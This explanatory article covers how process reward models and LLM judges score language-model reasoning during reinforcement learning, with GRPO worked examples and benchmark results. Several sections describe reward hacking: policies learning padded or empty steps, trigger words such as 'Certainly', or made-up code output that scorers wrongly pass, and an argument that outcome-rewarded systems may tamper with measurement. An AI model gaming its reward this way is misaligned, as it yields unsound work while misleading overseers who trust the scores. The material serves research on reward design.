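# How language models exploit process reward models and LLM judges during training

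## What are process reward models and LLM judges, and how do they train a policy?

A process reward model (PRM) is a model that scores each step of a written solution, usually a language model's solution to a math problem. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades another model's output. Developers use both to supply rewards in reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each one, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. PRMs and judges make mistakes, so the policy can learn to write text that raises the reward while the solution stays wrong or empty, which is called reward hacking.

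Most experiments on the subject use mathematical reasoning tasks and openly available models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Their results may not hold for much larger models or for tasks where correctness is harder to define.

### One solution and the rewards it can receive

Suppose a school buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils, keeps 18 pencils for the office and divides the rest equally among 6 classrooms. How many pencils does each classroom get? A policy answers in four steps:

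1. 5 × 12 = 60 pencils in all.
2. 60 − 18 = 42 pencils for the classrooms.
3. 42 ÷ 6 = 8 pencils per classroom.
4. Each classroom gets 8 pencils.

Step three is wrong because 42 ÷ 6 = 7, and step four repeats the error. The table shows what different scorers might return. The learned models' scores and comments are invented for the example.

| Scorer | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
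| Verifiable reward | The final answer and the known answer, 7 | 0 |
| Outcome reward model | The problem and the whole solution | 0.1 |
| Discriminative PRM | Each step, with the problem and the steps before it | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Generative PRM | The same | For step three: "42 divided by 6 is 7, not 8. Incorrect." |
| LLM judge | The problem and the solution, sometimes with a reference answer | "No", or a grade such as 3 out of 10 |

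A policy receives an outcome reward once, for its final answer or its whole output. The reward is called verifiable if a program computes it by comparing the answer with a known correct one or by running tests on code. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that such checks need problems with accessible answers, and that many of them give no feedback on the steps in between. An outcome reward model is a learned substitute that estimates from the text whether the solution is right. It needs no answer key when scoring, but it can be wrong.

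In the survey's notation, an outcome reward model takes a problem $p$ and a solution $\tau = (\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_n)$ and computes one score, $r = R(p, \tau)$. A PRM scores each step given the problem and the steps before it, $r_i = R(p, \tau_{1:i-1}, \tau_i)$. A discriminative PRM outputs only the score. Developers commonly build one by replacing a language model's next-word prediction layer with a layer that outputs a score. A generative PRM writes its verdict as text, with or without reasons, and a program extracts the score. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a generative PRM for questions that require searching through documents. Its verdict covers both the logic of a step and its support in the retrieved passages.

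According to Liu and colleagues, LLM judges are the most common kind of generative reward model, and they are often off-the-shelf models with no further training for the task. A judge that grades each step separately is also a generative PRM.

Bad reasoning can also earn a verifiable reward. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example chosen for its bad reasoning. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained only on final answers reached the correct answer, 12, by claiming that "there are 2 days in a day". An answer check gives this solution full marks, while a good PRM would give the faulty step a low score.

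### The training loop

The running example here is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to the success of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. One round of GRPO training works as follows.

1. The policy writes a group of $G$ solutions to the same problem. The DeepSeekMath experiments used 64.
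2. A reward model, a judge or a checking program scores every solution, which yields rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which is how much better the solution scored than the group average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters. Tokens (the words and word fragments in which a language model writes) become more probable if they belong to a solution with a positive advantage and less probable if the advantage is negative. A clipping rule limits how far a token's probability can profitably move in one update.
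5. A penalty term discourages the policy from drifting too far from a reference model, usually the model from which training started.

The updated policy then writes new solutions and the loop repeats.

Suppose the policy writes four solutions to the pencil problem and only one is right. Their verifiable rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the group, so *Reasoning Curriculum* discards such groups. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), takes its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

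The penalty in the last step uses the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from the reference model's. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it for each token as $\rho - \log \rho - 1$, where $\rho$ is the reference model's probability for that token divided by the policy's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The algorithm multiplies it by a coefficient, 0.04 in the paper's experiments, and subtracts the result from the objective. The paper describes KL penalties as the standard way to limit over-optimisation, in which further gains on a learned reward lower true performance. It also warns that an old reward model may no longer be adequate once the policy has changed, and one variant of the algorithm retrains the reward model on the policy's newer outputs.

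Many recent recipes omit the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* do so to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. The last two take their reward from a correctness check. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), which combines rewards for intermediate actions with an answer check, keeps a small penalty for stability. Dropping the penalty is probably a modest risk when the reward comes from an answer key, but when the main reward comes from a PRM or a judge, it removes one of the few limits on over-optimisation.

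GRPO can also use step scores. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* describes, the algorithm pools all the step scores in the group, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \sum_{\mathrm{index}(j) \ge t} \tilde{r}_i^{\,\mathrm{index}(j)}$$

Here $t$ is the token's position, $\mathrm{index}(j)$ is the position at which step $j$ ends, and $\tilde{r}$ is a normalised step score.

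Take a group of only two solutions to the pencil problem: the faulty one, with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and a correct one with 0.9 on all four steps. After normalisation a score of 0.9 becomes 0.58 and a score of 0.1 becomes −1.73. The advantages are then:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty solution, step scores | −2.31 | −2.89 | −3.46 | −1.73 |
| Correct solution, step scores | 2.31 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
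| Faulty solution, answer check only | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Correct solution, answer check only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Step three of the faulty solution receives the strongest push downwards, as intended. The two correct steps before it also receive negative advantages, because their sums include the failures that follow. If both solutions open with the same words, the pushes on step one roughly cancel. Deciding how much to reinforce each step for the rewards that follow it is called credit assignment, and the rule used here is only one option. For example, the PRM baselines in *The Imitation Game* (2026) use the lowest step score as the reward for the entire solution.

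### Why trainers want a score for each step

The first attraction of a PRM is that it gives more feedback. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this reward density and notes that a single final score does not show which tokens or steps contributed to the result. Step scores can also distinguish solutions that an answer check scores the same. If all the solutions in a group are wrong but some go wrong later than others, a PRM still ranks them, so the group produces an update, which it would not do under a verifiable reward.

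Step labels also show where a solution failed and how much of it was sound. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) observe in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that most model solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so labeling a whole solution "wrong" gives little information. They made this argument about training the reward model, which has to learn what an error looks like, but it applies to the policy too.

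Trainers also hope to use PRMs and judges where no answer key exists. Developers have extended PRMs beyond mathematics, and *BioPRM* (2026), a paper on checking biological laboratory protocols, lists versions for scientific and medical tasks. However, *The Imitation Game* tested two PRMs trained only on mathematical data and notes that this limits how meaningful their rewards are on its other reasoning tasks. The same paper's preferred reward uses a small LLM judge of 4 billion parameters, which receives the intermediate results of a reference solution and determines how far the policy's response got. This gives partial credit, but it requires a worked solution for every problem rather than just an answer key.

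Some of the early interest in process reward models (PRMs) came from AI safety. Uesato and colleagues argue that a system rewarded for outcomes has an incentive to tamper with how they are measured. If people evaluate each action on its own, the system gets no reward for an action's later effects on the measurement. Lightman and colleagues add that step-level feedback rewards reasoning that humans endorse, so it is more likely to produce reasoning that humans can follow. Both arguments assume that the step scores are accurate, but a learned PRM only approximates human evaluation.

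*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a PRM is a learned verifier, so it brings back the gameability that verifiable rewards had removed. In practice, most training does without PRMs. *ConsensusBench* (2026) describes training on outcome rewards as the dominant approach to LLM reasoning, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 did not use a PRM.

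### Early results, in selection and in training

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first comprehensive comparison of feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers for a natural-language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Human annotators marked the first major mistake, if any, in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. Without any reward model, a policy that learned from final answers alone got 23.5% of the answers wrong, against 22.3% for a policy that imitated human solutions. Their reasoning differed more, with faulty steps in 19.8% of the first policy's solutions that reached the correct answer, against 11.4% of the second's.

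They also trained policies against reward models. In the PRM version, the policy proposed 96 candidates for each step, the PRM picked the best, and the researchers fine-tuned the policy on the resulting solutions. When training started from the model that had imitated human solutions, this gave 12.9% wrong answers and 3.8% faulty reasoning. An outcome reward model gave 12.7% and 3.4%, which is no real difference given the noise in the human ratings. The results may be similar because the outcome reward model had apparently learned to check steps, even though it was trained only on whether final answers were correct. To the researchers' surprise, its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with labels for whether the final answer was correct only 77% of the time. They cautioned that this might be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right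 answer.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI worked at a larger scale and with harder problems, taken from the MATH dataset of competition mathematics. Their published dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions. They tested their reward models by best-of-N selection, in which a fixed model writes N solutions and the one the reward model scores highest becomes the answer. The PRM reached 78.2% on 500 held-out problems and beat both the outcome reward model and a majority vote among the solutions. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%. They attribute the difference between their results and the tie on GSM8K to the quantity of step labels.

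The paper is often cited in favour of using PRMs as rewards, but its experiments do not use reinforcement learning on the model that writes the solutions. In best-of-N selection, a scoring error leads to one bad pick and leaves that model unchanged. In training, the same error gives a bad solution a positive advantage, so the policy writes more solutions like it in the next round, and more of the scorer's inputs are cases that it gets wrong. Liu and colleagues report that PRMs are often better than outcome reward models for selection on multi-step problems, but that the advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can do better and PRMs may lead to severe reward hacking.

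In *MATH-SHEPHERD*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used PRMs for both purposes. They replaced the human annotators with an automatic procedure that labels a step by whether continuations from it reach the correct answer. They then applied PPO with a reward at the end of every step. The table gives the percentage of problems that two 7-billion-parameter models solved.

| Model and test | Before PPO | PPO with outcome reward model | PPO with PRM |
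|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |

Adding PRM-based selection raised the trained Mistral model's accuracy further, to 89.1% and 43.5%. These percentages come from checking final answers, so the gains reflect better problem-solving, not just higher PRM scores. Training on step scores can work, at least with a KL penalty (again with a coefficient of 0.04) and over the run length tested. Later work, summarised in *LeanPRM* (2026), automated the labelling at larger scale, for example with tree search.

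### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure. In the pencil problem, a policy might replace the division in step three with "Now let us divide the pencils carefully and check the result." A PRM might give this sentence 0.9 because it contains no error, although it contributes nothing to the solution. If the designers wanted sound reasoning as well as correct answers, the mask problem is an example of reward hacking with an answer check.

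Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Call the reward that the designers care about the true reward, and the one that they can compute the proxy. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the true reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average proxy reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

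$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy improves its score but makes the true result worse, and unhackable otherwise.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much to the owner. So incomplete proxies can be safe, but it is generally not obvious which ones are.

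The result is much more restrictive for policies that choose their actions with some randomness. Across the set of all such policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or be trivial, with the same value for every policy. The same holds when only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy are considered. For any finite set of policies, however, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. Language models do write with randomness, but a given network cannot represent every policy, and the proof concerns finite environments with simple reward functions, so the theorem is a strong warning for language models rather than a strict proof.

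The definition is also deliberately strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if any harmful change exists, even one that no training run would find. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked, and they noted in 2022 that developers had usually avoided hacking by taking some care. *VeriGate* (2026), however, warns that a policy trained directly on PRM scores can exploit systematic errors in them without reasoning any better. How much the policy can exploit these errors depends first on what the step scores measure and how often they are wrong.

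## What does a step score measure, and how often is it wrong?

Developers train PRMs to predict either whether a step is correct or how likely the solution is to reach the right final answer from there. Liu and colleagues call these targets correctness and value. A step's value can be high or low whether or not the step is correct.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a solution that shows how this happens. The problem asks for the whole number $n$ from 0 to 180 for which $\cos n° = \cos 568°$. The model correctly subtracted 360° to get $\cos 208°$. It also recognized that cosine is symmetric about 180°, but wrongly concluded that $\cos\theta = \cos(180° - \theta)$. The symmetry gives $\cos\theta = \cos(360° - \theta)$, so the right answer is 152, which the solution missed.

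Suppose a model makes this mistake four times out of five when it continues from $\cos 208°$. The step that reached $\cos 208°$ is correct, but its value is only 0.2. Now suppose a stronger model continues from the false identity, tests it on a familiar angle and repairs it half the time. The false step then has a value of 0.5. Unlike correctness, which depends only on the problem and the text, value also depends on which model writes the rest of the solution.

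A language model can exploit either kind of PRM. One that scores correctness can reward padding, like the empty sentence about dividing the pencils, and one that scores value can reward a false statement if solutions containing it tend to reach the correct answer.

### Where the step labels come from

The human labels in PRM800K mainly measure correctness. Lightman and colleagues told annotators to mark a step neutral if it was reasonable, correct and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. Their best scoring rule counted neutral steps as positive, and Zheng and colleagues did the same when they trained a PRM on the data. A correct step that makes no progress therefore counts as a good one. In an early phase of labelling, annotators extended solutions one step at a time, and many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that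 sounded sensible but barely advanced the solution.

Annotators qualified if they agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of the screening labels, so the researchers accepted some noise. Annotators knew the correct final answer, and in the main phase they stopped at the first negative step. In each of ten rounds, the researchers retrained the PRM and showed annotators the wrong-answer solutions that it scored highest, which directed human effort at the PRM's mistakes. Only 14% of the solutions in the dataset reach the correct answer, although 73% of the steps are correct. In a smaller simulation, this kind of selection made labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

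Labels from sampled continuations measure value. In *MATH-SHEPHERD*, Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A second model, the completer, continues the solution $N$ times from the step, which gives final answers $a_1, \ldots, a_N$. With $a^*$ as the correct answer, the step receives either a hard or a soft label:

$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

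The soft label directly estimates value. The hard label marks a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds, so it can reject correct steps and accept wrong ones. If a correct step leads to the right answer one time in five, all eight continuations fail with probability $0.8^8 \approx 0.17$, and the step gets the label "wrong". If the completer recovers from a wrong step one time in twenty, at least one of eight continuations succeeds with probability $1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$, and the step gets the label "right".

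| Continuations per step | Correct step (20% success) labelled wrong | Wrong step (5% recovery) labelled right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 19% |
| 8 | 17% | 34% |
| 16 | 3% | 56% |

Sampling more continuations reduces the number of correct steps labelled wrong but increases the number of wrong steps labelled correct. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they checked 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. Hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more, which they attribute to wrong steps being labelled correct. They used a 70-billion-parameter completer to get the 86% figure. For their training data, they used a 7-billion-parameter completer with eight continuations and included harder problems, so those labels may be less accurate.

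*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar figure outside mathematics. It uses sampled continuations to label the reasoning steps of a model that writes software tests, and human reviewers corrected 46 of 450 labels, or 10%. The true disagreement is probably higher, because the reviewers corrected existing labels instead of labelling from scratch.

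The third source is another language model, which reads each step and labels it correct or incorrect. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, labelled 788 steps by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. A single verdict from a 32-billion-parameter model matched their label on 76% of the steps, and a majority vote among 16 verdicts matched it on 89%. When the judge was given the correct final answer, its labels were more useful for training than single verdicts made without the answer, but less useful than majority votes. With the answer, the judge tended to pass flawed steps in solutions that reached it and to reject sound steps in solutions that did not.

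For the search tasks in *PRO-Step*, a language model's labels agreed with a human audit of 50 solutions 84% of the time. A separate audit by a stronger model measured agreement with κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. κ was 0.82 for steps that give an answer, 0.52 for search steps and 0.12 for reasoning steps. The paper attributes the low agreement on reasoning steps to the subjectivity of judging whether a piece of reasoning adds useful information. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that audit, but a PRM would have to make the same judgment to detect padding.

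These checks cover different tasks and are too small to rank the methods, but they suggest that 10% to 25% of labels are wrong. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) avoids much of the guesswork by checking steps with formal tools such as Z3, a program that tests whether a logical inference is valid. This only works for steps that a person or program can translate into formal logic.

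### How ProcessBench tests a PRM

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH, and two collections of mostly Olympiad-level problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Twelve openly available models wrote the solutions. The PRM has to find the first step that contains an error or conclude that there is none. The test ignores steps after the first error because it is often unclear whether a valid deduction from a false premise should count as correct.

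The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies. If $a$ is the share of faulty solutions in which the PRM finds exactly the right step, and $b$ is the share of sound solutions that it accepts, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a + b}.$$

A PRM that accepts everything has $b = 1$ and $a = 0$, so it scores zero. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two accuracies, so a PRM can't make up for missed errors by being lenient.

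Experts often disagree about where a hard solution goes wrong. Three annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked each solution, with access to the reference solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same result. Zheng and colleagues left about 30% of the solutions out of the test, most of them because no three annotators agreed. Among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators had agreed on only 48%.

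In the annotations, 3.5% of GSM8K solutions with a correct final answer still contained an error. The share was 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. This makes labels from sampled continuations less reliable, because they count every correct final answer as a success. On Omni-MATH problems, about half of those successes may involve an error, at least for models like these, which date from 2024 and have 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

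*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, describes several related tests. The task in MR-GSM8K and MR-MATH is also to find the first error in a mathematical solution. Big-Bench Mistake does the same for logic puzzles, and MR-Ben covers seven fields, including medicine and coding. PRMBench labels types of error, and one of its categories, simplicity, covers more than whether a step is correct. A language model inserts the errors in PRMBench, and people check them.

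### How the label source affects error detection

The Qwen team at Alibaba, which also built ProcessBench, compared the three label sources by training a version of the same 7-billion-parameter model on each (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*). The team tested how well each PRM found errors and how well it selected the best of eight solutions, averaged over seven sets of problems.

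| Source of labels | Training solutions | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average of four sets | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Sampled continuations (own data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Verdicts by a language model (own data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human annotation (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

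The two middle rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same solutions with different labels. The PRM trained on sampled continuations did better on GSM8K, where a correct step nearly always leads to a correct answer. It did much worse on Omni-MATH, where it accepted only 54% of the sound solutions, against 95% for the PRM trained on verdicts. This fits the arithmetic above, since many correct steps on hard problems don't lead to a correct answer and are labeled "wrong".

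The PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data failed in the opposite way. It accepted 95% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions and found the first error in 4% of the faulty ones. Used as a reward, a PRM like this would approve most of the mistakes in a policy's solutions to hard problems.

Human labels gave the best average with the least data, although PRM800K covers only MATH problems. The labels may not be the only reason, because PRM800K's solutions also differ from those in the other datasets. A version of GPT-4 wrote them, and most were chosen because an earlier PRM scored them highly even though they were wrong.

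Best-of-8 accuracy nearly reverses the ranking of the PRMs trained on the team's own data and on human labels. None of the four beat a simple majority vote, which got 66.2%. Wang and colleagues also found that PRMs trained on sampled labels selected solutions better on MATH than those trained on PRM800K, and they credited the larger dataset and a closer match to the solutions being scored. Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that best-of-N selection checks only final answers. A PRM therefore benefits from approving a solution that reaches the correct answer through flawed steps, and may score lower if it rejects that solution.

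ProcessBench includes 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite a faulty step. Averaged over the benchmark's four sets of problems, a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data found the error in 3.8% of these solutions, and one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. In best-of-8 selection, four openly available PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. A PRM that does this works much like an outcome reward model, although it returns a score for every step.

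Soft labels performed about as well as hard labels on unfiltered data and clearly worse once the team had removed the noisiest examples. Requiring more than one successful continuation before calling a step correct also made results worse. The team's best method kept a solution only if the sampled continuations and a language model put the first error at the same step. About 40% of the solutions met this condition, and a PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on the language model's labels for all 860,000.

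The 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM were trained on a larger dataset filtered in this way. The table compares their average F1 scores with results from Zheng and colleagues and from Rahman and colleagues.

| Model | Type | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Discriminative PRM | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Discriminative PRM | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted LLM judge | 61.9 |
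| ScalePRM, 14 billion parameters | Generative PRM | 67.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted LLM judge | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Discriminative PRM | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Discriminative PRM | 78.3 |
| o1-mini | Prompted LLM judge | 87.9 |

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) still found Qwen2.5-Math-PRM the strongest overall in its own comparison, although the paper's new method did better on the MATH portion. The top of the table is probably out of date for prompted judges, since OpenAI released o1-mini in 2024 and Liu and colleagues report that models that are better at solving problems tend to be better judges. Running such judges on every step of every solution in a training run is expensive, so the scores of smaller PRMs still matter. Even the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM found the error in only 58% of the faulty solutions that reached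 the right answer.

### Do reward models use the question?

A PRM can also give the right score for a poor reason. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how changes to the input affected the scores and selections of four openly available reward models, three PRMs and one outcome reward model. In some tests they removed the question, the first half of the steps, the last half, or everything except the final answer. In others they paired each solution with the wrong question or replaced the numbers in the question with random ones.

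Removing the question changed a small Skywork PRM's scores least. Removing all the steps changed them far more, and so did altering the numbers in the question, especially on GSM8K. The table shows the resulting best-of-N accuracy, averaged over four sets of problems at the largest N tested for each reward model.

| Reward model | No selection | Full input | Question removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
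| Skywork PRM, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork PRM, 7 billion | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama PRM, 8 billion | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |
| Llama outcome reward model, 8 billion | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score whether a solution is coherent and do not check whether it answers the question. But the losses from removing the question look less trivial when compared with the gains from selection. Selecting with the outcome reward model added 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it, so the question accounted for 29% of the gain. For the three PRMs, the share was between 7% and 23%, though differences of a few tenths of a point can be noise.

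The wrong-question results also suggest that reward models do not ignore the question entirely, since swapping it wiped out the benefit of selection for both Llama models. Solutions usually repeat the numbers and the goal, so a reward model can probably score most of them by checking their internal consistency, and the question affects the score mainly when it conflicts with the solution. A solution could therefore score well if it misread the problem at the start but stayed close to its wording and then reasoned consistently. Xu and colleagues did not train a policy, so they did not test whether one would learn to produce such solutions.

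### Why a good test score does not make a PRM safe to optimise

The solutions in ProcessBench came from models that weren't trained to score well on the PRMs under test, so their mistakes, such as the misremembered cosine identity, are accidental. Training against a PRM pushes a policy toward whatever the PRM scores highly, which can be text that ordinary models almost never write.

Suppose a PRM gives full marks to a kind of empty solution that the starting policy writes once in 10,000 attempts. A test with 3,400 cases would probably contain none, so the F1 score would be unaffected. Rahman and colleagues trained a policy on 17,000 problems with 16 solutions to each, so one pass produces 272,000 solutions. About 27 of those would be of the empty kind, and each of the 27 could receive a large positive advantage.

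ProcessBench is also not designed to catch padding. Its annotators looked for errors and missing justifications, so a solution full of true but useless steps can count as sound. PRMBench's simplicity category comes closer to testing for this, but its cases are also fixed, while a policy keeps changing during training. Liu and colleagues warn more generally that accuracy on such tests may not predict how a reward model performs in selection or reinforcement learning.

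Wang and colleagues report a result that supports the same conclusion. Before they trained the policy on their PRM's scores, selecting solutions with the PRM beat a majority vote by 2.2 percentage points on MATH. Afterward, it did 1.2 points worse, and its lead on GSM8K shrank from 3.2 points to 1.0. They suggest that the PRM was no longer good enough for the stronger policy. The policy may also have learned to write solutions that the PRM overrates, and their experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

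## Why does stronger optimisation turn scoring errors into exploits?

A scorer that is rarely wrong becomes unreliable if it gets enough chances to make a mistake. Suppose a PRM or judge passes 5% of wrong solutions. If a policy writes 16 wrong solutions to a hard problem, and the scorer's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56.$$

With 64 wrong solutions, the chance is 96%.

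Real errors are not independent, because solutions to the same problem resemble each other. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. They report an intraclass correlation of 0.53 among eight solutions to the same problem, where 0 means errors don't cluster and 1 means all eight share the same result. This figure is for programs that check final answers, and it may partly reflect differences in problem difficulty. If it also held for a PRM, the beta-binomial, a standard model of clustered events, would lower the 56% to about 15%. Fewer problems would then have a wrong solution that passes, but those problems would often have several.

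Taking more samples does not separate correct solutions from wrong ones that also pass. Suppose 1% of the policy's solutions to a problem are correct, and the scorer passes all of these but also 5% of the wrong ones. About 83% of the accepted solutions are then wrong, whether the policy samples 100 solutions or 10,000. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes the same point about unit tests and LLM judges.

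### What training adds

Training makes accepted solutions more common, and GRPO reinforces each one most when few solutions pass. If one wrong solution out of 16 passes and the other 15 fail, its advantage is 3.87. If eight correct solutions also pass, its advantage is 0.88. Scoring errors therefore have the most influence on problems that the policy can't yet solve.

One lucky pass does not create a habit, however. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived an equation for the share $p$ of wrong solutions during GRPO training with an unreliable scorer:

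$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. TPR is the share of correct solutions that the scorer passes, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of wrong ones that it passes. Everything except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction. A scorer that passes 90% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones has $J = 0.85$, so wrong solutions die out, though more slowly than with a perfect scorer. The researchers saw the predicted change of direction at $J = 0$ when they added artificial errors to the rewards while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs.

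Some policies can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH problems when trainers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were accurate. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30%.

The equation is reassuring only while $J$ stays positive, and training can change $J$ if the scorer's errors depend on what the policy writes. Suppose a policy's solutions are 30% correct, 3.5% empty and 66.5% wrong in other ways. The scorer passes 90% of the correct solutions, all of the empty ones and none of the rest, so its false positive rate is again 5%. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of solution by its chance of passing, then rescales the total to 100%. This is much simpler than GRPO, but it shows the mechanism.

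| Round | Correct | Empty | Other wrong | False positive rate | Solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 3.5% | 66.5% | 5% | 30.5% |
| 1 | 88.5% | 11.5% | 0% | 100% | 91.1% |
| 10 | 74.9% | 25.1% | 0% | 100% | 92.5% |
| 20 | 51.0% | 49.0% | 0% | 100% | 94.9% |
| 40 | 11.2% | 88.8% | 0% | 100% | 98.9% |

Training first removes the ordinary mistakes, so accuracy rises. After the first round, the only wrong solutions left are the empty ones that pass, so $J$ drops from 0.85 to −0.10. The empty solutions then slowly displace the correct ones because they pass slightly more often, so accuracy falls while the reward keeps rising. If the scorer passed every correct solution, the empty ones would have no advantage, and accuracy would level off at about 90%.

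Egashira, Vero and colleagues observed both outcomes in real training runs (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026). They added known errors to an exact checker for sums of decimal numbers and used it to train models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker also accepted answers close to the right one, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50 and progress stalled. Accuracy also stalled when the checker passed any solution containing the word "Certainly". When the word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. The policy had started to write Python-like code, which it could not run, and make up the output, rather than simply inserting the word.

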